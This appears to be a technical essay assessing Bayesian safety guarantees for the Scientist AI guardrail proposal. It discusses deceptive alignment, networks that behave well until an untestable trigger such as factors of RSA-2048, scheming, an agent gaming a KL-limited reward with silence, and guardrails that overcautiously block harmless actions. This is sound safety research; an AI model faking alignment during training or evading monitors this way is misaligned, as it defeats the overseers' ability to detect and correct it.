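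If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the 80% hypothesis would be the closer of the two, and the posterior would eventually converge on it. The expected log loss would then be 0.847 nats per flip, higher than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

A common remedy is to give the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P_η(h | D) ∝ P(h) P(D | h)^η.

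Raising the likelihood to a power η corrects the posterior exactly if the likelihood's only fault is that it counts the evidence the wrong number of times. Suppose a faulty sensor records every coin toss ten times, so that 7 heads and 3 tails appear as 70 and 30. A Bayesian who treats these as 100 independent tosses will be far too confident about the coin's probability f of landing heads. With η = 0.1, the likelihood f⁷⁰(1 − f)³⁰ becomes f⁷(1 − f)³, which is the correct likelihood for the ten real tosses. Cooling a posterior instead increases the influence of the data. This can also be right when a model is trained on augmented images, because they supply evidence that the likelihood leaves out.

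In the example with two false hypotheses, a fixed learning rate only delays the problem:

| Throws of the fair coin | Learning rate | Odds for the 80% hypothesis | Predicted chance of heads | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 55 heads, 45 tails | 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 80% | 0.916 |
| 55 heads, 45 tails | 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 68% | 0.763 |
| 5,050 heads, 4,950 tails | 0.1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 80% | 0.916 |

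A posterior can also fail to settle on the nearest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted linear models that assumed the same amount of noise in every observation to data in which the noise varied. As the dataset grew, the posterior's weight shifted to models with more and more variables. This happened both when they averaged over models of different sizes and when they used a Bayesian form of ridge regression. They also showed that the standard theorems about convergence to the nearest hypothesis do not apply to this ordinary kind of regression. Their remedy, SafeBayes, sets the learning rate from the data and tends to set it low when the posterior fails to concentrate. They describe its results on their data as encouraging.

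Jewson points out that no single learning rate can correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model, so some statisticians replace log loss with another measure of fit. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an observation approaches zero, so one strange observation can greatly change the answer. Several alternatives limit that influence. Many of these measures have the same unique optimum as log loss if one of the hypotheses is true, but they generally favour different hypotheses if none is. Each measure can still have a unique optimum in that case, so uniqueness isn't enough to choose between the optima, and the choice depends on which errors matter most.

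### Priors over weights and priors over theories

The Scientist AI proposal puts its prior on theories about the world and uses its network's weights only to calculate the posterior, so results about priors over weights may not apply to it directly. Izmailov and colleagues stress that the prior that matters is the one over functions, which depends on both the prior over weights and the network's architecture. Researchers choose bell-shaped priors over weights mostly for convenience, and few would say that the resulting priors over functions reflect what they believe about photographs.

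A prior that favours short descriptions would probably treat the black corner pixels better. A theory in which they affect the label needs extra text to say how, so it starts with less weight than one that ignores them. This protection is incomplete, because there may be very many theories that use the corners, and their weights add up. With this prior too, the posterior is the same as the prior wherever the data provide no evidence, no matter how exactly a network computes it.

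The cold posterior results apply less directly. Several of their causes, such as augmented images and mean-field approximations, are specific to certain ways of training image classifiers. The results don't show that sharpening would improve a posterior over well-chosen theories.

A prior-fitted network has a single trained setting of its weights rather than a posterior over them, but its output approximates a posterior over the hypotheses that generate its simulated tables. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found that averaging several separately trained networks improved their log score by 1.7% to 3.1% on tables within the range used in training, so a single network left some avoidable error. Sampling many weight settings around one trained network removed less of this error.

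The task experiments are the closest to the Scientist AI, because in both the hypotheses are about something outside the network. If the inference machine trained on situations generated from a small, fixed collection of theories, its optimum would be the narrow predictor for that collection. A larger network trained for longer might then get worse at handling theories outside the collection. Developers could reduce this risk by continually drawing new theories from a broad prior, which would make the broad solution the optimum. They couldn't safely rely on the network to depart from a narrow optimum in a helpful way, as networks did on many regression tasks, because nobody has shown that this happens with theories about the world.

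Misspecification affects theories as well as weights. Bengio and colleagues exclude it by assuming that at least one of the theories is correct. That theory has to be right about how the data were recorded as well as about the physical world. If every available theory treated the three websites in the earlier medical example as independent sources, each repetition would count as new evidence in the posterior. A network that calculated this posterior more exactly would reproduce the error more closely.

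## What can a Bayesian posterior guarantee from finite data?

Even if one of the theories is true and a network calculates the posterior exactly, the posterior can be wrong about a hazard, because the data so far may favour a false theory. Several theorems limit how wrong it can be, but with finite data these limits depend heavily on the true theory's prior probability.

### Convergence with unlimited data

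Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if a theory is drawn at random from the prior and generates independent observations, the posterior concentrates on that theory with probability 1 as observations accumulate, provided no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The posterior probability of any claim about the theory is a martingale, meaning that its expected change is always zero, and a bounded martingale converges with probability 1. The limit is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones because the frequencies of outcomes over unlimited observations identify the theory.

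Doob's theorem allows failures on any set of theories with a total prior probability of zero. Miller discusses an extreme case in which the prior puts all its weight on one theory. The theorem still holds, but the posterior is wrong whenever another theory is true. If the theories can be put in a list, as computer programs can, and each has a positive prior, there are no exceptions, because any set containing even one theory has a positive probability.

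The exceptions can be much more numerous when the unknown is an entire distribution. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that posteriors can fail to converge in simple problems of this kind (Kleijn, 2016, *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*). He also proved that, in a topological sense, most combinations of a truth and a prior produce a posterior that never settles on one distribution. In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis added examples from estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution.

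A posterior can fail even when the prior includes theories arbitrarily close to the truth. Suppose the data are whole numbers, and the true source produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The prior gives half its weight to a false theory in which 1 has probability 1/4 and each later number is three quarters as probable as the one before. The other half is divided among theories numbered k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Theory k matches the truth up to the number k, apart from a slight rescaling, but rules out anything larger.

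Now suppose the prior weight of theory k shrinks in proportion to e^(−4^k). A thousand draws will typically include a number around 10, which eliminates every theory with a smaller k. The remaining theories have a total prior weight of roughly e^(−1,000,000), and the draws favour them over the false theory by a factor of only about e^288. The false theory therefore has the higher posterior probability, and its lead grows as more data arrive.

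Lorraine Schwartz found a condition in 1965 that prevents this. The prior must give positive weight to the theories within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. Weight on the numbered theories doesn't count, because each one rules out something that really happens, which makes its divergence infinite. Schwartz also required that statistical tests be able to distinguish the truth from theories that are not close to it. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that this approach guarantees convergence at every point that meets the conditions, whereas Doob's leaves out an unspecified set of points. Neither theorem gives a number of observations after which the posterior is safe to use.

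### A limit on total error

A different result applies to any amount of data, and the observations don't have to be independent. Ray Solomonoff, who devised the prior over all programs, and Marcus Hutter proved bounds on the total error of a Bayesian predictor. Let T(x) be the probability that the true theory gives to a sequence x, and let w be that theory's prior weight. The Bayesian mixture M averages over all theories, including the true one, so

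M(x) ≥ w T(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log T(x) + log(1/w).

The mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed the true theory's by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description and the true theory is 20 bits long, the limit is 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the expected number of bad predictions. When the mixture's probability for a yes-or-no event is off by at least 0.1, its expected loss exceeds the true theory's by at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of such errors is at most 693. For a true theory of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 35,000.

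This is a strong guarantee for a system that makes billions of similar predictions, but it doesn't limit when the errors occur or how serious they are. Giving a harm a probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.5 is an error of 2.76 nats, as in the earlier example of a rare query. A limit of 13.9 nats allows five such errors, which could come after a million perfect predictions, the first five times someone tries something new. The bound also covers only predictions of what the system later observes, not its answers about actions that nobody takes.

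### Listening to the most pessimistic theory

A guardrail needs a guarantee about the particular action it is evaluating. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the one who is right may lose. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the risk. The difficulty is deciding which members to take seriously.

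Their first guardrail picks the theory for which the posterior probability multiplied by the predicted chance of harm is largest. It then uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

Here the guardrail would use theory B's estimate of 90%, whereas the posterior average is about 22%.

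If the observations are independent and the true theory has a positive prior, this estimate eventually becomes at least as high as the true chance of harm. By Doob's theorem, the true theory will at some point have the highest posterior and keep it. From then on, any theory with a larger product of posterior and chance of harm must assign a higher chance of harm than the true theory does, because its posterior is no higher.

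The guarantee holds only from that point on, and the guardrail cannot detect when it has been reached. With each observation, the log-odds of the true theory against a rival grow on average by the KL divergence between their predictions. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ and a rival has one half. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the true theory needs about 1,300 observations to become as probable as the rival. If the theories differ only in rare situations and the divergence is a millionth of a nat, it needs about 13 million.

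### When the data depend on earlier actions

Observations are rarely independent in practice, since an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't assume independence, using the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, W = 1/P(truth | data). If the data come from the true theory, the expected value of W never increases as more data arrive.

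Suppose the true theory and a rival each have a posterior of one half, so W is 2. The true theory gives heads a probability of 60% and the rival gives it 30%. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior rises to 2/3 and W falls to 1.5. If it lands tails, the posterior falls to 4/11 and W rises to 2.75. The average value of W after the toss is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 2, the same as before the toss.

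Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The paper compares W to the price of a stock. If a stock that offers no expected profit had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that point. Applied to W, Ville's inequality gives

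P(truth | data) ≥ δ × P(truth) at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the true theory has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 5 in 100 million.

No theorem this general could give a much stronger guarantee. Suppose that the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two give the same probabilities to everything afterwards. That observation will occur one time in 20. When it does, the true theory's odds against the rival fall by a factor of 20, and no later data can restore them.

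### How many theories must the guardrail heed?

The simplest harm bound from this result multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted chance of harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ × P(truth). With a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the divisor is about 0.00000005. A theory with a posterior of one in a million that predicts a 10% chance of harm makes the bound greater than 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

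Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by removing the division and considering only some of the theories. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 and α = 0.1, they would keep only the first two, because the third theory's 0.06 is less than a tenth of 0.96. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

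If α is less than δ × P(truth), the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the guardrail can't underestimate the harm. The set is finite, but the guarantee requires a very small α when the true theory has a small prior. The following figures assume that the leading theory has a posterior of one half:

| α | Largest possible number of theories in the set | Prior the true theory must exceed for a 95% guarantee |
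|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 (impossible) |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 0.02 |
| just under 0.00000005 | about 10.5 million | about 2⁻²⁰ |

A guardrail with the smallest α would refuse an action if any one of up to about 10.5 million theories predicted too much harm. Such a theory is easy to construct by adding an exception, such as "but this action causes a disaster", to a theory that explains all the data. If nobody has tried the action, the data can't count against the exception, so the new theory is less probable than the original only because its extra length lowers its prior. When the original theory has nearly all the posterior, a version with an exception of up to 24 bits stays in the set of theories the guardrail checks.

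Twenty-four bits is only about three characters of text, but 20 bits is also very short for a true theory of the world. If the true theory were 1,000 bits long, α would have to be small enough to admit exceptions of about 1,004 bits, or 125 characters, which is enough to describe a particular action and say that it leads to disaster. More data would help only if they bore on that action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor might reduce it by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They also note that finding the set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

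Considering so many theories does have a benefit. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the system's sensors record harm. While the sensors work properly, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data don't favour either. With a small enough α, the set is very likely to contain both. If the first theory treats tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering, before any data distinguish the theories.

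### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine had a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both lists had a one, and each payment was that average plus random noise. If a payment exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was near the best arm's average reward, so pursuing high rewards was dangerous.

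The agent started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updated them after each payment. It chose arms at random but favoured those with higher expected rewards, for up to 25 turns. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit C. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting:

| How the guardrail estimated harm | Result |
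|---|---|
| Using the true hidden list, as an ideal benchmark | Almost no explosions when C was small, many when C was 10% |
| Averaging over the posterior | No explosions when C was small; frequent explosions and generally less reward than the benchmark when C was larger |
| Highest estimate in the limited set, α near 0 | Few explosions, but it blocked almost every arm, so rewards were low |
| Highest estimate in the limited set, α near 1 | Few arms blocked and frequent explosions |
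| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the limited set with a small α |

Even the benchmark was unsafe at C = 10%, because small risks accumulate. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

With intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005. The settings that let the agent earn much therefore had little or no theoretical protection.

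A separate test measured how often the limited set's estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimates were usually too low when α was large. The overall rate was high because the estimates overstated the danger of safer arms. Throughout, the agent could calculate the posterior exactly, and the truth was one of 1,024 known possibilities.

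### Does the true theory have a positive prior?

Every harm bound in the paper requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If its prior is zero, the lower limit on its posterior is also zero, and the bound gives no protection. The posterior may also never converge. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the coin is fair and the only two theories are equally wrong, like the 20% and 80% heads theories in the earlier example, each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often.

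*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned essay that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, argues that the condition is circular. To check it for a system used in open-ended situations, developers would have to verify that the system's theories model the world well enough to predict harm. If they could do that, they would already have most of the assurance the bound was supposed to provide. The essay adds that when the condition fails, no weaker version of the guarantee holds.

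Part of the answer to this argument is that nobody has to identify the true theory to give it a positive prior. A prior over all computer programs includes every computable theory. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a positive prior for every causal model they consider. They base their claim that these models cover all known science on the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. This makes it plausible that the true theory has a positive prior, but known scientific models are approximations, so covering them all doesn't ensure that any model under consideration is exactly right.

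Including so many theories also weakens the bound. A true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a guardrail that has to take such improbable theories into account will refuse almost anything new. A narrower set could give the true theory a higher prior, but developers would then need a reason to believe the set contained it, which is where the essay's objection applies.

Some guarantees survive even if the exact truth is missing, contrary to the essay's claim. With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence, as noted in the 2024 paper, although those theories may be wrong about harm. Ville's inequality also gives a weaker guarantee for a theory that is almost true. If the KL divergence between that theory and the truth over the entire sequence of data is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the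 probability of any event to 0.1, so a 95% guarantee that the theory stays in the set would become 85%. But over a million observations, this requires an average divergence of only 0.00000002 nats per observation.

The 2024 paper treats the condition as a limitation and proposes looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, rather than a single theory that is right about the whole world. People often reason about danger this way, cautiously considering what could go wrong without modelling everything else. The paper doesn't derive such a bound.

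### Imitators in new situations

Theories with untested exceptions also cause problems for a system that averages over the posterior. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it, usually in proportion to its KL divergence, for moving away from a base model that has learned to predict human text. The penalty is meant to stop the new model from doing things that people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that it can fail even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

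Any theory of how people behave has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If describing the event and the switch takes 25 extra bits, the variant starts with 2⁻²⁵ of the original theory's weight and keeps that share until the event, because both have made identical predictions. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about 2⁻²⁵ when the event occurs. An agent can switch to that behaviour and continue indefinitely while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 25 bits, or 17 nats.

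The KL divergence required doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator was trained on. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the data grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They conclude that developers can't safely relax the limit on KL divergence by much when they have more data.

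They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model that is not explicitly Bayesian. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the permitted divergence. After those, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added little more.

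The agent did this less consistently with 10 nats. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A 10-nat limit roughly corresponds to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. The experiment supports the theory's claim that simple behaviour uses few nats, but it doesn't test whether a more capable agent would find a catastrophic strategy.

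The proposed remedy uses the limited set of theories from the cautious guardrail. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives it, and the probability left over is its chance of asking a person for help. If the set contains the true theory of human behaviour, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Anything people would never do then has a probability of zero, so an agent with a finite KL limit can't do it. Requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But this method also needs a positive prior on the truth, and nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently.

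### Safety relative to the posterior

The 2024 harm bounds compare a guardrail's estimate with the chance of harm under the true theory. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead use the posterior to calculate the increase in the log-odds of harm, and call a predictor dangerous if that increase exceeds the acceptable maximum. They describe the posterior as what can reasonably be expected given the available information, and distinguish it from the unknown distribution that generates the data.

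This choice avoids the tiny probabilities and enormous sets of theories in the earlier bounds but gives up their guarantee about the real world. Suppose releasing an answer would cause serious harm half the time, but the dataset contains no sign of this. Under the posterior, the chance of harm is 0.1% whether or not the system releases the answer. By the 2026 definition, releasing it adds no risk, so a predictor that releases it doesn't count as dangerous. More compute would bring the predictor's estimate closer to 0.1%, and only new data or a different prior could bring it closer to 50%.

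## Could a model be dangerous before training reaches the optimum?

When an objective has a unique optimum, a predictor that reaches it has no freedom to pursue aims of its own, but real networks stop short of the optimum. Most predictors with a given loss above the minimum might make errors with no common direction, but one with the same loss could make a few errors that all help bring about one outcome. The average loss wouldn't distinguish the two.

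### A goal inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how such a predictor might arise. Training searches for weights that give a low loss. The resulting network might itself be an optimiser that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimiser. Programmers choose the training objective, but the inner objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

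The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimiser performs well during training to keep its goal from being changed. In one example, a robot moves around a small grid for five rounds. Training favours reaching corner A and can change the robot only after each of the first two rounds. The robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, and it knows the rules. If it goes to B in the first round, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the last three.

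For this to happen, the network must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect that selection pressure to end. Hubinger and colleagues think the first condition is most plausible when the training tasks reward planning from one episode to the next. Training on a fixed dataset does not reward such planning, which counts in favour of the Scientist AI. The second condition is easier to meet, because a system that learns about the world in general will also learn how developers train AI.

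More compute could help or hurt, because a larger network is better able to represent the training objective faithfully but is also expected to be more likely to contain an inner optimiser.

### The 2021 debate about Bayesian learners

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gave a Bayesian answer to this problem, the cautious imitator described earlier. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any leading theory of human behaviour. Suppose one theory gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The imitator takes the first action 30% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and otherwise asks the person to choose. As long as the true theory is among the leading ones, a theory with a hidden goal can't make the imitator do anything the person would never do.

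In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agent's three clients, starting with 531,441 theories of how the agent chose. It referred about 487 of roughly 12,300 requests to the agent, and all three clients stayed in all 20 runs.

Cohen announced the result in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, saying that the method limits what inner optimisers could accomplish. In the discussion, he suggested that more intelligence might solve the problem. Hubinger replied that the protection came from an inefficient training process, not from an intelligent model. A Bayesian learner keeps track of a huge number of theories, while ordinary training is a local search that ends with a single network, usually the easiest one to find that behaves well. He expected developers to use the more efficient local search however much compute they had. The existence of a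 safe network would not help much if that search found a deceptive one first.

Cohen answered that a capable learner could ignore irrelevant theories and still reach almost the same posterior. He added that a learner would be noticeably less intelligent if it overlooked plausible theories, since science depends on generating many hypotheses. Hubinger called this a good point but doubted that training processes would be so competent. He thought local search was too weak to do science itself but strong enough to find a network that could.

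Another participant proposed a setup closer to the Scientist AI's inference machine. A network would be trained on simulated worlds drawn from a broad prior and rewarded for abstaining when unsure. If the real world were another draw from that prior, the network couldn't detect when training had ended. Hubinger objected that a competitive system would need real text, which contains many clues about the date and the stage of development. A deceptive network could also behave well until it received a signal that developers can't produce in a test, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Enough testing would reveal a network that misbehaved at random, but not one that waited for this signal. The two agreed that the difficulty was the assumption that the real world is a draw from the prior, and Hubinger seriously questioned whether it would hold in practice.

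Cohen's argument is about what a good approximation to the posterior would do, while Hubinger's is about what local search finds. Both matter for the Scientist AI. Its target is a posterior, but its developers would probably use local search to train the network that approximates it, so a guarantee about the exact posterior doesn't answer Hubinger's objection.

### A bound for every stage of training

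The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues tries to answer it with Theorem 5.26. The theorem concerns dangerous predictors, those whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the accepted maximum. It sorts all predictors into loss bands, each covering a narrow range of values of the training objective J, and uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
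- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction in any band.

At every step t of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these fractions, so it can't exceed that bound either, however training moves predictors between bands. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the overall probability is at most one in a million.

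Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once we grant C_bad, the limit on how much training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors. Formally, they require only that C_bad be finite, which rules out very little. If the dangerous share of a band, R_shell, is one in a billion, training can't multiply it by more than a billion, because a share can't exceed 1. If C_bad is that large, or 1/R_shell, the theorem's bound equals 1 and every trained predictor could be dangerous. The safety argument therefore depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and the authors acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

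### Training that ignores consequences

They expect C_bad to be small because training is consequence-invariant. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, but may not favour one predictor over another because of those effects. This rules out even rewarding a predictor for avoiding harm. It also rules out choosing between two saved versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, since a version whose forecasts made people more predictable would have an advantage.

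The formal definition considers ways of relabelling the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. It requires training to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the published forecast is between 25% and 75%, the probability that the number goes up equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden target of 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This would steer the number towards 10 without a wrong forecast.

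Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of the number going up from 5 must forecast a 25% chance of it going up from −5. The predictor with a target of 10 breaks this rule by forecasting 75% in both cases. But the paper points out that a predictor that steered the number towards 0 would obey it. The protection depends on an outcome having equally probable counterparts, and it's unclear how many there would be for a real harm such as an AI copying itself to an outside server. The paper calls this a critical caveat but doesn't analyse it.

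The exact posterior has this symmetry, but a partly trained network almost certainly doesn't, so the paper requires it only of the training process. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some property that affects training, such as how sharply the loss changes with the weights.

### How rare are coordinated errors?

Appendix B of the paper breaks the bound into four parts. The logarithm of the dangerous fraction in a band is at most the sum of three terms minus a fourth:

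- The first term measures how well the properties that affect training predict which predictors are dangerous.
- The second measures how far random initial weights favour dangerous predictors, compared with a neutral baseline.
- The third is the logarithm of the number of error patterns that could bring about the harm.
- The fourth, which is subtracted, measures how rare those patterns are. It is the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can vary, multiplied by a rate.

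The authors expect the fourth term to be much larger than the others, because the number of possible queries is astronomical and any particular harm depends on relatively few of them. In their simplest case, a predictor's overall error points in a random direction in a space with many dimensions. Suppose that 1% of the dimensions matter for the harm, and that a predictor is dangerous if at least 2% of its squared error falls in them. Their formula gives these limits:

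| Independent dimensions of error | Dimensions that matter for the harm | Upper limit on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 3 in a billion |
| 100 | 1 | 82% |

The proportions are the same in every row, so the protection comes entirely from the number of independent dimensions. A network uses the same weights to answer every query, so its errors probably vary in far fewer independent ways than there are queries. The paper accepts that the fourth term can collapse if the harmful errors lie in the directions where predictors with equal loss vary most.

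Bengio and colleagues give an illustration in which a guardrail monitors a chatbot that could cause severe mental harm to 100 users, but only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any particular one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure depends on independence, which the paper's theorem doesn't assume.

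One misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 errors. Suppose that one predictor in 10,000 interprets "this reply will harm the user" as "the user will complain about this reply". People who are gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot may not complain, so this predictor could approve every harmful reply. The dangerous fraction would then be at least 10⁻⁴. The paper acknowledges that such a shift in meaning would be dangerous but predicts that it would be rare, because it would clash with other statements about harm in the training data.

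Many errors could also work together if they served a single goal. Hubinger argued in the 2021 discussion that a network might contain only a simple procedure for finding and carrying out good strategies, and use it to work out a complicated deceptive plan when needed, without having to store the plan. The Scientist AI's predictor would have no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder, but the same weights could produce the same plan each time. If training favoured general planning ability because that ability helps to predict people, training could make dangerous predictors much more common without ever rewarding harm.

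As with the single rare query discussed earlier, the errors might barely raise the average loss. If each of the 10,000 queries had a weight of one in a billion, errors as large as the one on that query would add less than 0.00003 nats in total.

### Counting arguments

The claim that dangerous predictors are rare is a counting argument. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes this as an argument that an X is much more likely than a Y if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y. AI safety researchers have more often used such arguments to predict danger. Joe Carlsmith, for example, discussed one in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Its premise is that many possible goals could lead an AI to scheme, while relatively few would make it behave as intended for the right reasons.

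Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, rejected this reasoning, pointing out that a similar argument wrongly predicts that ordinary networks will fail on new data. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet trained networks often do well on new data. One reader agreed that the strict version of the counting argument wrongly treats all goals as equally likely, and considered a looser version weak evidence. Another replied that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers worked out how to prevent it, and that nobody yet has comparable methods for preventing scheming.

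Bengio and colleagues use counting to reach the opposite conclusion, that training is unlikely to find a dangerous predictor. The same objection applies to their argument. Functions that do well on new data are also a tiny minority of those that fit the training data, yet training finds them, so rarity alone doesn't make training unlikely to find dangerous predictors. But the theorem doesn't rely on a simple count, because R_shell weights predictors by how often random initial weights produce them, and C_bad accounts for training's bias toward some predictors over others. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the claim that C_bad is small needs separate evidence.

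### How to test the claim

To try to refute a claim that R_shell is small, the paper proposes training many networks from different random starting weights, recording their losses, and searching for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those where trained networks cluster. Finding many would count against the claim. Finding none would not prove it, because even if 1,000 independently trained networks all passed safety tests, the true dangerous fraction could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes the tests would expose every dangerous network, including one that behaves safely until it receives a signal.

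R_shell is hard to measure because it concerns networks with random weights. A network that guessed at random would have a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰¹ of answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, so researchers can't collect untrained networks with a low loss by drawing random weights. If they found many dangerous networks after training, they would know that the product of C_bad and R_shell was large, but not which of the two made it large. One proposal is to borrow methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

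Another proposed test addresses C_bad. Researchers could compare networks with similar loss and check whether the gradients or curvature of the loss predict which ones fail on a harmless stand-in for the real danger. If they predict these failures well, that would suggest that training can accidentally favour dangerous networks.

### Hidden agendas in the posterior itself

All of this concerns the gap between the network and the posterior, but in 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that the posterior itself could be the problem. A short computer program can simulate an entire universe. If intelligent beings evolved there, they might realise that someone elsewhere was making important decisions with a prior that favours short programs. They could make their universe's output match the data until a critical question came up, then give a false answer. A network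 that matched the posterior more closely would reproduce that answer more faithfully.

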